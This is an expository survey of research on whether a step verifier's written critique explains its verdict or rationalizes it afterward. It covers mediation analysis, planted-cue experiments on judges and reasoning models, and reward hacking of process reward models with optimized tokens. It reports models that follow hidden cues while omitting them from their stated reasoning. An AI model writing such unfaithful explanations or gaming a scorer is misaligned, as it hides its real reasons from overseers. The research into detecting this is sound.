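# Whether a Step Verifier's Written Critique Explains Its Verdict or Rationalizes It Afterward

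## Step critiques, verdicts, and what it means for one to cause the other

Language models solve mathematics problems in written steps, some of which are wrong. A verifier is a model that judges such a solution. Some verifiers grade the solution as a whole, while a step verifier judges each step separately. Researchers usually call a step verifier a process reward model, or PRM, because developers use its scores as rewards in training. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions. The first PRMs were classifiers that produced only a number for each step. A newer kind, the generative PRM, writes a short assessment of the step, called a critique, and gives the step a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", called a verdict. From here on, "step verifier" means a generative PRM.

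Written critiques are appealing largely because people can read them. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a step verifier named ThinkPRM and argued that its written checking "opens a window to the reasoning process of the verifier". That is true only if the critique affects the verdict. A verifier may work out in its critique that a step is wrong and mark it wrong for that reason. It may also decide on the verdict while reading the step and then write a critique to defend it, which is a rationalization. The output can be word for word the same in both cases. In the first case, a mistake in the critique is a reason to distrust the verdict, but in the second, the verdict rests on something the reader has never seen.

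Researchers have studied versions of this question in step verifiers, in judges (language models that score or compare whole answers) and in models that solve problems and show their working. A result about one kind of system is only indirect evidence about another. Checking a line of algebra is a different task from producing it, and a model could rely on its own text in one task but not the other.

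### What a step verifier reads and writes

Suppose a step verifier is given the problem 3(x − 2) = 12 and a three-step solution. The first step, "3x − 6 = 12", is right. The second, "3x = 6", is wrong, and the third, "x = 2", follows from it. (The correct answer is 6.) For the second step, the verifier writes something like "Adding 6 to both sides gives 18 on the right, not 6. The step is incorrect." The first sentence is the critique and the last word is the verdict.

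ThinkPRM's format is close to this. Khalifa and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers). They prompted it to critique each step of a solution in order, end each critique with "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and stop at the first incorrect step. They then trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 of the resulting texts. In one, about the area of a square with a perimeter of 32 feet, QwQ-32B-Preview copies out the step that divides 32 by 4, confirms the division, and puts "correct" in the box.

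Developers can get a verdict from such a text in two ways. They can have a program search for the boxed word, or they can use the probabilities that the language model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To score a whole solution, Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM finish its critiques, appended the question "Is the solution correct?", and computed P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If "yes" has probability 0.03 and "no" has 0.57, the score is 0.05. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio as the step score in many generative PRMs.

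A verdict's probability can reveal influences that the boxed word doesn't. A change to the input might lower the probability of "incorrect" from 0.95 to 0.60, which is a large effect, but the boxed word will usually stay the same. In practice, the scores are coarser than this example suggests. Khalifa and colleagues note, as a limitation of generative PRMs, that their scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

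The order of the critique and the verdict also matters. A critique-first verifier writes its reasons and then its verdict, while a verdict-first verifier writes "Incorrect" and then explains. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after a verdict cannot have influenced it. Published formats sometimes mix the two orders. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model named GenRM-CoT to write out a check of a solution and then answer yes or no on the solution as a whole. In one of their samples, a word problem about streaming subscriptions, the model quotes the faulty line, marks it "(Incorrect)", and only then works out what the line should have been. The mark on the step is therefore verdict-first, although the final "No" is critique-first.

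Step verdicts are usually tested on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models. The solutions cover 400 problems from the grade-school set GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which run up to Olympiad level. Human experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. Three experts read each one, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. Each label gives the position of the earliest error, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. The algebra solution above would get the label 1.

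Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is unclear whether steps that follow from an error should count as correct. For example, "x = 2" follows from "3x = 6" even if "3x = 6" is wrong. Checking steps is useful because a solution can contain an error and still reach the correct answer. In their data, experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K.

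A verifier's score on each part is an F1 score, which combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

the harmonic mean of the two. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 the score is 0.72. A verifier that passes everything has b = 1 and a = 0, and so scores 0, although its plain accuracy on GSM8K would be 48%. The formula takes in positions and nothing else. A verifier could fill its critiques with nonsense, name the right steps, and get full marks, so a high ProcessBench score is no evidence about the relation between critique and verdict.

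### Why the critique can come first and decide nothing

The output of a critique-first verifier has a simple mathematical description. Let "solution" stand for everything the verifier reads: the problem and the steps so far. Then

p(critique, verdict | solution) = p(critique | solution) × p(verdict | solution, critique).

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses the same formula for problem solvers, replacing the solution with the question, the critique with the model's chain of thought (CoT, the working it writes before it answers), and the verdict with the model's answer. The formula describes how the verifier generates text: it samples a critique and then a verdict.

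The formula does not show whether the reasons in the critique led to the verdict. Its second factor conditions the verdict on both the solution and the critique, but does not specify how much the verdict depends on each. The factor reduces to p(verdict | solution) if the verdict does not depend on the critique, and to p(verdict | critique) if it depends on the critique alone. In both cases, the verifier writes the critique first and the formula holds.

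The rule that yields the formula also lets us write the same joint probability in the other order, as p(verdict | solution) × p(critique | solution, verdict), which describes a verdict-first verifier. A critique-first verifier and a verdict-first verifier could therefore produce the same pairs of critiques and verdicts with the same frequencies. If they did, a reader who could not see which part came first could not tell the two verifiers apart, no matter how many transcripts they read.

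In working systems, the solution remains in the verifier's input when it gives its verdict. Zhang and colleagues define GenRM-CoT's score as the probability of "Yes" given the problem, the solution and the critique together. The architecture allows this because each token can depend on all the tokens before it, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* So the verdict on "3x = 6" can depend on the critique's sentence about adding 6 to both sides, but also directly on "3x − 6 = 12" and "3x = 6", and on whatever the verifier computed while processing them, before it wrote the critique.

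The verifier can also see its earlier verdicts when it judges a step. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once their step verifiers mark one step incorrect, the verifiers become more likely to mark the following steps incorrect. They call this step label interference but give no rate for it. In the algebra case, a verifier that continued past the error might mark "x = 2" wrong because the word "incorrect" appears a few lines above, regardless of what its critique says about "x = 2".

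With its weights fixed, a language model's internal state depends only on the text in front of it. An experimenter can therefore replace the verifier's critique with another and let the model continue, and nothing of the old critique remains. This wouldn't work with a person who has made up their mind, because they would remember their decision. The substitution directly measures p(verdict | solution, critique) for a critique the experimenter chooses. But if the verifier would hardly ever write such a critique about this solution, its response may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

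### Faithful, plausible, sound

A critique can be a good explanation in several largely unrelated ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two of them. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model is right.

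Anyone can check a critique of a mathematical step against the step itself, so we can also judge whether the critique is sound. A critique is sound if its claims about the step are true and support the verdict. Soundness, too, is separate from faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives the right argument for the task, since the model may have reached the same conclusion in a different way.

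Imagine a verifier that marks a step incorrect whenever the number on the right-hand side has gone down. It marks "3x = 6" incorrect, because 12 has become 6, and it would pass the corrected step "3x = 18". On this problem it is right both times, for a bad reason. Here are four critiques that it might write of "3x = 6":

| Critique | Faithful | Plausible | Sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The number on the right went down from 12 to 6." | yes | no | no |
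| "You must divide by 3 before you move the constant, or the equation breaks." | no | yes | no |
| "3x − 18 and 3x − 6 generate the unit ideal in the ring of rational polynomials." | no | no | yes |
| "Adding 6 to both sides gives 18, not 6." | no | yes | yes |

The first critique is true and identifies what caused the verdict, but it gives no reason to reject the step, since many correct steps make a number smaller. The second sounds like a classroom rule, and a hurried reader might accept it, but it is false because either order works. The third means that the two equations have no solution in common, so one cannot follow from the other. An algebraist would find this conclusive, but most readers would not understand the critique.

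The fourth critique, which opened this section, is the best of the four mathematically, but it is unfaithful for this verifier. The same sentence would be faithful if it came from a verifier that does the addition and compares 18 with 6, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which verifier wrote it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out judging faithfulness against correct answers, since a faithful account of a wrong decision will look wrong. So the expert labels in ProcessBench can show whether a verdict is correct, and a mathematics teacher can check whether a critique is sound, but neither can show whether the critique reports what decided the verdict.

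They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They grant that unfaithful explanations can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with the highlights but learn nothing about how the system works. A critique could help an overseer in the same way, by reading better when the verdict is right.

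Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a yes-or-no standard is too strict. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few words and must leave some of it out, so they call for grading faithfulness by degree, within particular tasks or types of input. The "yes" and "no" in the table are possible only because the imagined verifier is so simple.

### Direct and mediated effects

A graph linking the solution, the critique and the verdict helps show how far the critique causes the verdict. One arrow runs from the solution to the critique, because the verifier writes about what it has read. Another runs from the critique to the verdict. A third runs directly from the solution to the verdict, because the solution is still in the verifier's input. The solution's influence along this third arrow is the direct effect, and its influence through the critique is the mediated effect.

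Bao and colleagues classify problem solvers by the causal links between the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. In a causal chain, the answer depends on the reasoning and has no separate link to the instruction. In a common cause, the instruction drives both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, so the model is explaining a belief rather than reasoning towards one. In full connection, the instruction affects the reasoning, and both affect the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer. The same model can fit different structures on different tasks: GPT-3.5-Turbo looked like a causal chain on GSM8K and like a common cause on long additions. If step verifiers behave similarly, which is an inference, whether a verifier uses its critiques may differ between algebra and geometry.

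Swapping critiques between solutions makes it possible to measure the two effects. Consider two hypothetical critique-first step verifiers. Given the flawed step "3x = 6" and its own critique of that step, each verifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to "incorrect". Given the corrected step "3x = 18" and its own critique ("Adding 6 to both sides gives 18, as the step has it"), each assigns 0.05. In normal use, the two verifiers are indistinguishable. An experimenter then shows each verifier the flawed step followed by the corrected step's critique.

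| Step | Critique | First verifier | Second verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flawed | its own | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| corrected | its own | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| flawed | the corrected step's | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Write P(step, critique) for the probability of "incorrect". The total effect of the flaw is P(flawed, own) − P(corrected, own) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, for both verifiers. The direct effect is what remains of this when the flaw is present but the critique is the one for the corrected step:

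direct effect = P(flawed, corrected step's critique) − P(corrected, own critique).

For the first verifier that is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and for the second 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83. The mediated effect is what the flawed step's own critique adds:

mediated effect = P(flawed, own critique) − P(flawed, corrected step's critique).

That gives 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 for the first verifier and 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07 for the second. For each verifier, the two parts sum to 0.90. The first verifier's verdict depends mostly on its critique, while the second would have marked the step wrong almost regardless of what it wrote.

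In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) made this kind of measurement on problem-solving models, following the statistician Judea Pearl's account of mediation. They altered a problem, collected the reasoning for the altered version, and then paired each version of the problem with the other's reasoning. They measured accuracy instead of the probability used in the example above. Two models roughly resembled the two verifiers in that example. On GSM8K, giving ChatGPT the reasoning from the altered problem lowered its accuracy by 56.3 points, while altering the problem and keeping the reasoning lowered it by about 1 point. For GPT-4, the drops were 21 and 30 points, respectively.

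Their direct effect is defined differently from the one above, which matters when comparing studies. They hold the original reasoning fixed and change the problem. In the algebra case, that means showing the corrected step with the flawed step's critique. If the first verifier then gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.70, the direct effect is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. Adding the mediated effect of 0.75 gives 1.00, which is 0.10 more than the total effect. The excess arises because the step and critique interact, so the same change of critique moves the verdict further when the step is flawed. Both definitions are legitimate, but only with the first do the direct and mediated effects add up to the total.

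A large direct effect is not in itself a defect. In the swap, the verifier reads "3x = 6" and then a critique that wrongly says the right side is 18. The second verifier's verdict follows the algebra, as a careful checker's should. The first verifier's verdict follows the critique, so anyone who could insert a false sentence there could make it pass a wrong step. But an overseer can also find the reasons for the first verifier's verdict in its critique and dispute them. The second verifier may well be more accurate but harder to oversee by reading its critiques.

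### When there are two texts

Reasoning models complicate the graph. Many of them first produce a long stretch of working, often called thinking, and then a shorter answer with its own explanation. A step verifier of this kind may produce pages of thinking about "3x = 6" before it writes a two-line critique and a verdict. ThinkPRM is simpler because its critiques and boxed labels are part of the thinking. Where the thinking and the critique are separate, either, both or neither could cause the verdict, so an experiment on one does not show whether the other has an effect.

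Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, put random content into the thinking of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as it solved problems, and separately into the visible steps that follow. On addition problems, its accuracy fell from 0.996 to 0.994 with corrupted thinking and to 0.278 with corrupted visible steps. Corrupting the visible steps also lowered accuracy more on the competition problems of the Math500 set, though the drop was smaller than on addition. Accuracy there fell from 0.962 to 0.956 with corrupted thinking and to 0.858 with corrupted visible steps.

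Fu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the thinking has no effect on the answer. They corrupted the thinking but kept the visible steps fixed, so those steps still contained whatever the thinking had contributed to them. The result concerns only the thinking's direct effect, and the thinking may still affect the answer through the visible steps. A test of a step verifier could mislead in the opposite way. If an experimenter replaces the short critique but leaves the thinking in place, the verdict may not change even though written reasoning decided it, because that reasoning was in the thinking.

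### Accurate without causing, and causing without telling all

Suppose an experimenter has run the swap and has the two effects. They still do not translate directly into "faithful" and "unfaithful".

The second verifier, whose critique adds only 0.07, may add 6 to 12 internally when it reads the second step, get 18, and register the mismatch with 6. That result would settle the verdict and also shape the critique, which reads "Adding 6 to both sides gives 18, not 6". The critique would then accurately report what caused the verdict, despite having almost no effect on the verdict itself. Bao and colleagues call this structure a common cause and associate it with unfaithful answers. Unfaithfulness is only a risk here, since a model may correctly explain a belief it already holds. The swap cannot distinguish this verifier from one that rejects the step because the number on the right got smaller,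 but whose critique describes an addition error. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the computation inside the model or change the input so that the two rules give different verdicts, for instance by using a correct step in which the number on the right goes down.

The reverse case uses the first verifier, whose critique adds 0.75. An experimenter gives it the corrected step "3x = 18" along with a planted cue, an irrelevant detail added to the input to test whether it changes the verdict. Here the cue is a note saying that a teacher has marked the step wrong. The verifier writes "The solution does not show the addition of 6 to both sides" and marks the step incorrect. When the experimenter replaces this critique with the one the verifier writes without the note, the verdict returns to "correct". The critique therefore caused the verdict, but the note caused the critique, and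 the critique doesn't mention the note.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports this pattern in problem solvers, where a hint that the model never mentions can still change the answer through the written reasoning. The paper objects to studies that count every such omission as unfaithfulness, and prefers to call it incompleteness, because any short text leaves out most of the computation behind it. This fairly corrects the claim that the reasoning was a sham, but it is less helpful to an overseer. The critique of "3x = 18" faithfully reports the last link in the causal chain but omits the first, which made the verdict wrong. Someone who reads that the solution skipped a line of working may argue that the line is too obvious to need writing out, and will never learn that there was a note.

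## Experiments that plant a cue and check whether the critique admits it

Researchers plant cues like the teacher's note in the last example. Nobody can list everything that influences an ordinary verdict, so nobody can check whether a critique of it is complete. But if an experimenter changes the verdict by adding one sentence to the input, a critique that doesn't mention that sentence has left out something that affected it.

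The model judges each item twice, first without the cue and then with it. The experimenter keeps everything else the same, including the item, the instructions, the order of presentation and the sampling settings. Some experimenters instead put a cue in both runs and reverse its direction, for instance by swapping the labels on two answers. The experimenter then counts the verdicts that changed to get a verdict shift rate, and the critiques that mention the cue to get a cue acknowledgment rate.

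If planting a cue changes the verdict and the critique omits the cue, the critique is at least incomplete. If the verdict stays the same, the test does not rule out rationalization, because the model may have ignored the planted cue and relied on another that the experimenter did not consider.

The design comes from work on models that answer questions. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that a model swayed by a biased prompt would write a chain of thought that justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on reasoning models in 2025, with the answer planted as a hint. According to *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), the models often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it in their reasoning.

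Zaman and Srivastava have since reproduced the effect in problem-solving models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then added a hint toward a randomly chosen different option. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in XML metadata, or black squares marking the option. When a model switched to the hinted option, its reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, dataset and type of hint. In two larger models, one of them a reasoning model, the lowest omission rate was about 65%.

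### Judges and labels

Models that judge responses are closer to step verifiers than models that solve problems are, since judges and verifiers both assess existing work. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, the experimenters added a one-sentence label for each response, for example that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. The judge picked the better response and gave a brief reason. The experimenters then swapped the two labels and asked again. In other runs, the labels gave the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity, or attributed the response to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source.

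The table gives the results for the date labels. The shift is in percentage points towards the response labelled 2025, and "mentions" is the share of reasons that refer to the dates.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentions | Stories: shift | Mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
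| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude-3-Haiku, the sixth judge, had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Across all the labels, the average shift was about 18 points on factual answers, where judges mentioned the label 10% of the time on average, and 23 points on stories, where they mentioned it 2% of the time. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges lean on labels more when the criteria are open-ended. If so, labels should matter less for a line of algebra, which is easier to check than either kind of response, but that is an inference. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

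Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip, but their tables report a net figure, the difference in how often the judge picks the first response under the two labellings. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study with the same prompt and two judges, gives the raw rates behind GPT-4o's 30 points. GPT-4o picked the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label, and in 42 when it had the 1950 label. At least 30 verdicts therefore changed, and as many as 86 could have, because changes towards the older answer cancel changes towards the newer one in the net figure.

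In practice, planted cues often change verdicts in both directions, so the changes partly cancel out. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, planted twelve kinds of irrelevant feature in pairs of responses and counted the changes in each direction. Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 of its 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. The net loss was 93 correct verdicts (2%), but 675 verdicts (15%) changed. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the imbalance was due to chance with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts that compares the two counts of changes.

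The rate of mentions also covers all the reasons a judge wrote, including those for verdicts that the labels didn't change, so it may not show how often the judge mentioned the labels when they did change its verdict. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of 200 reasons. The other 86 reasons are enough to cover both runs for 43 pairs, so every verdict behind its net shift of 32 could belong to a pair for which it never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's rate was zero, so it omitted the dates from its reasons for whichever verdicts changed. *The Silent Judge* also found a rate of zero for GPT-4o, and for Gemini-2.5-Flash, under every label it tried. GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in the two studies, so they are better treated as one result than as a finding and its replication.

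A judge can also mention a label that hardly affects its choice. When labels described the people who wrote factual answers as black or white, Qwen3-235B referred to ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its net shift was only 3 points. Unless many changes cancelled out, the model cited ethnicity even though it had little influence on the choice. A high rate of mentions therefore doesn't prove that the stated reasons are faithful.

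The output format is the main limit on these results as evidence about step verifiers. The prompt requires the judges to give the selected response before the reason, so their reasons cannot have influenced their choices. The experiments show that such a verdict-first judge can follow a label and then explain its choice by something else. A critique-first verifier might resist the label better, because it would have to work through the algebra before giving a verdict. Or it might write a worse critique under the label's influence and then follow that critique faithfully. We can't determine from verdict-first data which is more likely.

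### Fixing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared verdict-first judging with a format in which the judge writes its evidence first. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so a good judge should usually call a tie. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs and called ties on 94 and 92 of them, respectively.

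The judges saw the pairs under five conditions. In "blind", the summaries had no labels. In "truth", labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program, though for the paraphrases only one of the two labels was correct. "Flip" reversed these labels, and "placebo" replaced them with a credible badge that carried no information. In "reveal-after", the judge gave a verdict under reversed labels, then saw the correct ones and could revise the verdict.

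Verdict-first judges followed the labels closely. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred candidate 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs. When the labels presented candidate 1 as the language model's, Gemma, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B each preferred it in all 1,000 pairs. Even the placebo badge raised Gemma's count to 960. The reversed labels are harder to interpret because the paper's method section and appendix give conflicting accounts of which candidate they favour.

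Tapwal and colleagues condense these movements into an anchoring score. Let L be the rise in the share of verdicts that favour the labelled side, O the rise in the share that favour the other side, and T the rise in ties, with any fall counted as zero. Then

anchoring = L / (L + O + T),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For Gemma-2-9B under true labels, L = 1.00 − 0.54 = 0.46, and O and T are zero, so the score is 1. The score measures the direction of the movement and ignores its size. With the evidence-first format, Qwen2.5-7B moved by 0.010 towards the labelled side and 0.003 towards the other, which gives a score of 0.010 / 0.013 = 0.77. This sounds like heavy anchoring, but L amounts to 10 verdicts in 1,000.

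Tapwal and colleagues measure the explanations in two ways, neither of which counts how often a judge admits the label's influence. The first compares the explanation written under a label with the blind explanation, using only pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. A program turns each text into a vector, and the measure is (1 − cos) / 2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. But a value of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, and two short texts about the same pair of summaries would normally have a positive cosine, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The second measure is the share of explanations that are closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of its opposite, which an explanation can be without mentioning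 the label. That share was about 43% for Mistral-7B and at most 10% for three of the other judges.

Their remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support each note, and gives no verdict. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer change. Finally, it adds up the scores and states a preference. The labels remain in the prompt throughout, so they could still affect the notes.

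With this format, Gemma-2-9B called a tie in 937 pairs without labels and in 925 with true labels, and split its few remaining preferences almost evenly. In the reveal-after condition, verdict-first judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts once they saw the correct labels, while judges with fixed notes changed 5% to 22%. The remedy also reduced the effect of tone. When the experimenters rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts, verdict-first preferences moved towards it by 4 to 11 points, and evidence-first preferences by at most 2.

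Of the judge studies here, this one best supports the claim that writing the evidence first can protect a verdict from labels. But the ties make it hard to tell how much it helps. A tie is usually correct on these pairs, and a judge that called everything a tie would appear completely immune to labels. A stricter test would use pairs in which one summary is slightly better and the label favours the worse one. Step verifiers normally have to mark a step correct or incorrect and can't call a tie, so this study is only weak evidence that the remedy would work for them.

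Tapwal and colleagues also tried a milder format that told the judge to consider the same four criteria, without fixing any notes. On paraphrases, true labels moved Mistral-7B's preferences by 71 points under this format, worse than the 45 points under plain verdict-first judging. The paper describes the format as reasoning before deciding, but the printed prompt lists the verdict before the explanation, so the result is weak evidence about critiques written before the verdict.

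Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that their study covers only summaries, gives no confidence intervals, and doesn't measure variation between random seeds. They regard resistance to cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. Their formal definition of faithfulness conflicts with the causal account in the previous section. It requires the verdict's probability, given the evidence, to be the same with and without the explanation. That condition holds when the explanation has no effect on the verdict, so a verifier that relied on its critique would fail it. Their experiments test for resistance to cues instead of applying this definition.

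### When a cue works through a critique that never names it

The main objection to counting unmentioned cues is that a critique can reflect a cue's influence without naming it, as with the teacher's note. Zaman and Srivastava used several other tests to look for such cases in problem-solving models, focusing on reasoning that omitted the hint.

One test replaced the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. Hinted answers changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in the most favourable setting for the small models, where the other 40% stayed the same without any reasoning.

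A second test alters the model itself. The experimenters trained a model further to make it unlearn one step of its reasoning, then asked it for the answer with no written reasoning. If the answer changed, the model had relied on something expressed in that step. In Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained such a step. This standard is lenient, because one such step makes the whole chain count as faithful. The test also shows only that the model uses the step's content, and the hint may still be missing from every step.

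Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance at k = 16 was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase with k as a sign that much of the omission is compression, meaning that the hint is part of the reasoning but the model only sometimes has room to write it down. But the chance rises with k whenever mentions occur at random. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

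They anticipate this reply, and argue that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat in the small models. That doesn't follow if the underlying rates differ, since a rate near zero also gives a nearly flat curve. And someone overseeing a verifier will usually read only one critique, so a mention in another sample won't help them.

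The mediation test is more convincing. Zaman and Srivastava gave a model the original question without the hint, together with the chain of thought it had written when the hint was present. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the probability of the hinted answer still rose in all three small models. The hint had therefore changed the reasoning enough that the reasoning alone could shift the answer, although it never mentioned the hint. The mediated effect was generally larger than the direct effect for the black squares. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which reveals the answer, so the reasoning can add little beyond a justification.

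These tests are good evidence that not all such reasoning is a sham. But as with the teacher's note, the reader never learns about the cue. Mediation also cannot explain the results for verdict-first judges, because they gave their reasons after choosing. Those reasons were short and had to leave something out, but in *The Silent Judge* they mentioned the clarity, fluency and completeness of the answers but not the cue.

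In the same work, Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether a chain of thought mentioned the hint. When it reported a mention, it was right 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found. Their results from the dots and unlearning tests held when they kept only cases with no hint words in the reasoning. Still, an acknowledgment rate from an automatic detector needs checking by hand, particularly when mentions are rare.

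### Style and logic in step scores

The closest evidence about individual steps comes from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. These models score each step but write no critique, so the study shows what can change a judgement about a step but can't test whether a critique would acknowledge that influence.

They began with solutions from ProcessBench and had GPT-4o edit them. Some edits changed only the style, by rephrasing a step, padding it, trimming it or reordering its sentences. The average score then fell by no more than 0.04. Other edits broke the logic. When the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. An unfounded assumption in the reasoning cost 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. Attaching the solution to an entirely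 different question lowered the averages by 0.32 and 0.20, which is surprisingly little. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which model penalizes this mismatch more.)

On this evidence, ordinary changes of style barely affect step scores, and errors that the model misses are the greater danger. Style mattered more when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximize the score from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork. The score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never rose above about 4%. They then took the trained model's solutions to new problems and rephrased them without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model had averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

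They also searched directly for words that raise scores. Appending 100 optimized tokens to eight flawed solutions raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same attack raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score only from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered Qwen's scores.

The small Skywork model did not score GPT-4o's edits, so its size may explain part of the contrast. But the experimenter's choice of cue probably matters too. A rephrasing written by GPT-4o is a weaker test than wording an optimizer selected because it sways the model. If the same is true of step verifiers, which is an inference, a verifier could pass a test with a few handpicked cues and still be easy to sway.

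### A cue test for a step verifier

None of these experiments gives a critique-first step verifier a planted cue and then checks whether its critiques mention the cue. Such a test could use 200 steps from ProcessBench, half of them correct and half the earliest error in a solution. The verifier would judge each step twice without a cue, with fresh sampling each time, and once with a cue that contradicts the expert label.

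The simplest cue is a claim about who wrote the step. If the previous line is "3x − 6 = 12", a note might attribute the wrong step "3x = 6" to a mathematics professor and the correct step "3x = 18" to someone who had failed the course. Authorship has no bearing on whether either step follows, but such labels can influence judges. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o picked the first of two factual answers 62 times in 100 when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as unknown, and 44 times when the labels were reversed.

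A confident tone requires more care, because the cue is part of the step. The experimenter could change "3x = 6" to "Clearly, 3x = 6". A critique that quotes the step will then repeat "Clearly", which shouldn't count as an acknowledgment. The critique should count only if it says the tone affected the assessment. Tone affects some models more than others. When Zhou and colleagues made the worse of two responses more assertive and the better one less so, Claude-3.7-Sonnet got 5.9% of its previously correct verdicts wrong, compared with 35.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

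A visible final answer has some relevance to the verdict, since a correct answer is some evidence about the steps that led to it, and verifiers can anchor on a reference answer. The experimenter can reduce this problem by showing a wrong answer that agrees with the wrong step, such as "x = 2" beside "3x = 6". The verifier might then pass the step because it leads to the displayed answer, in which case a faithful critique would include that comparison.

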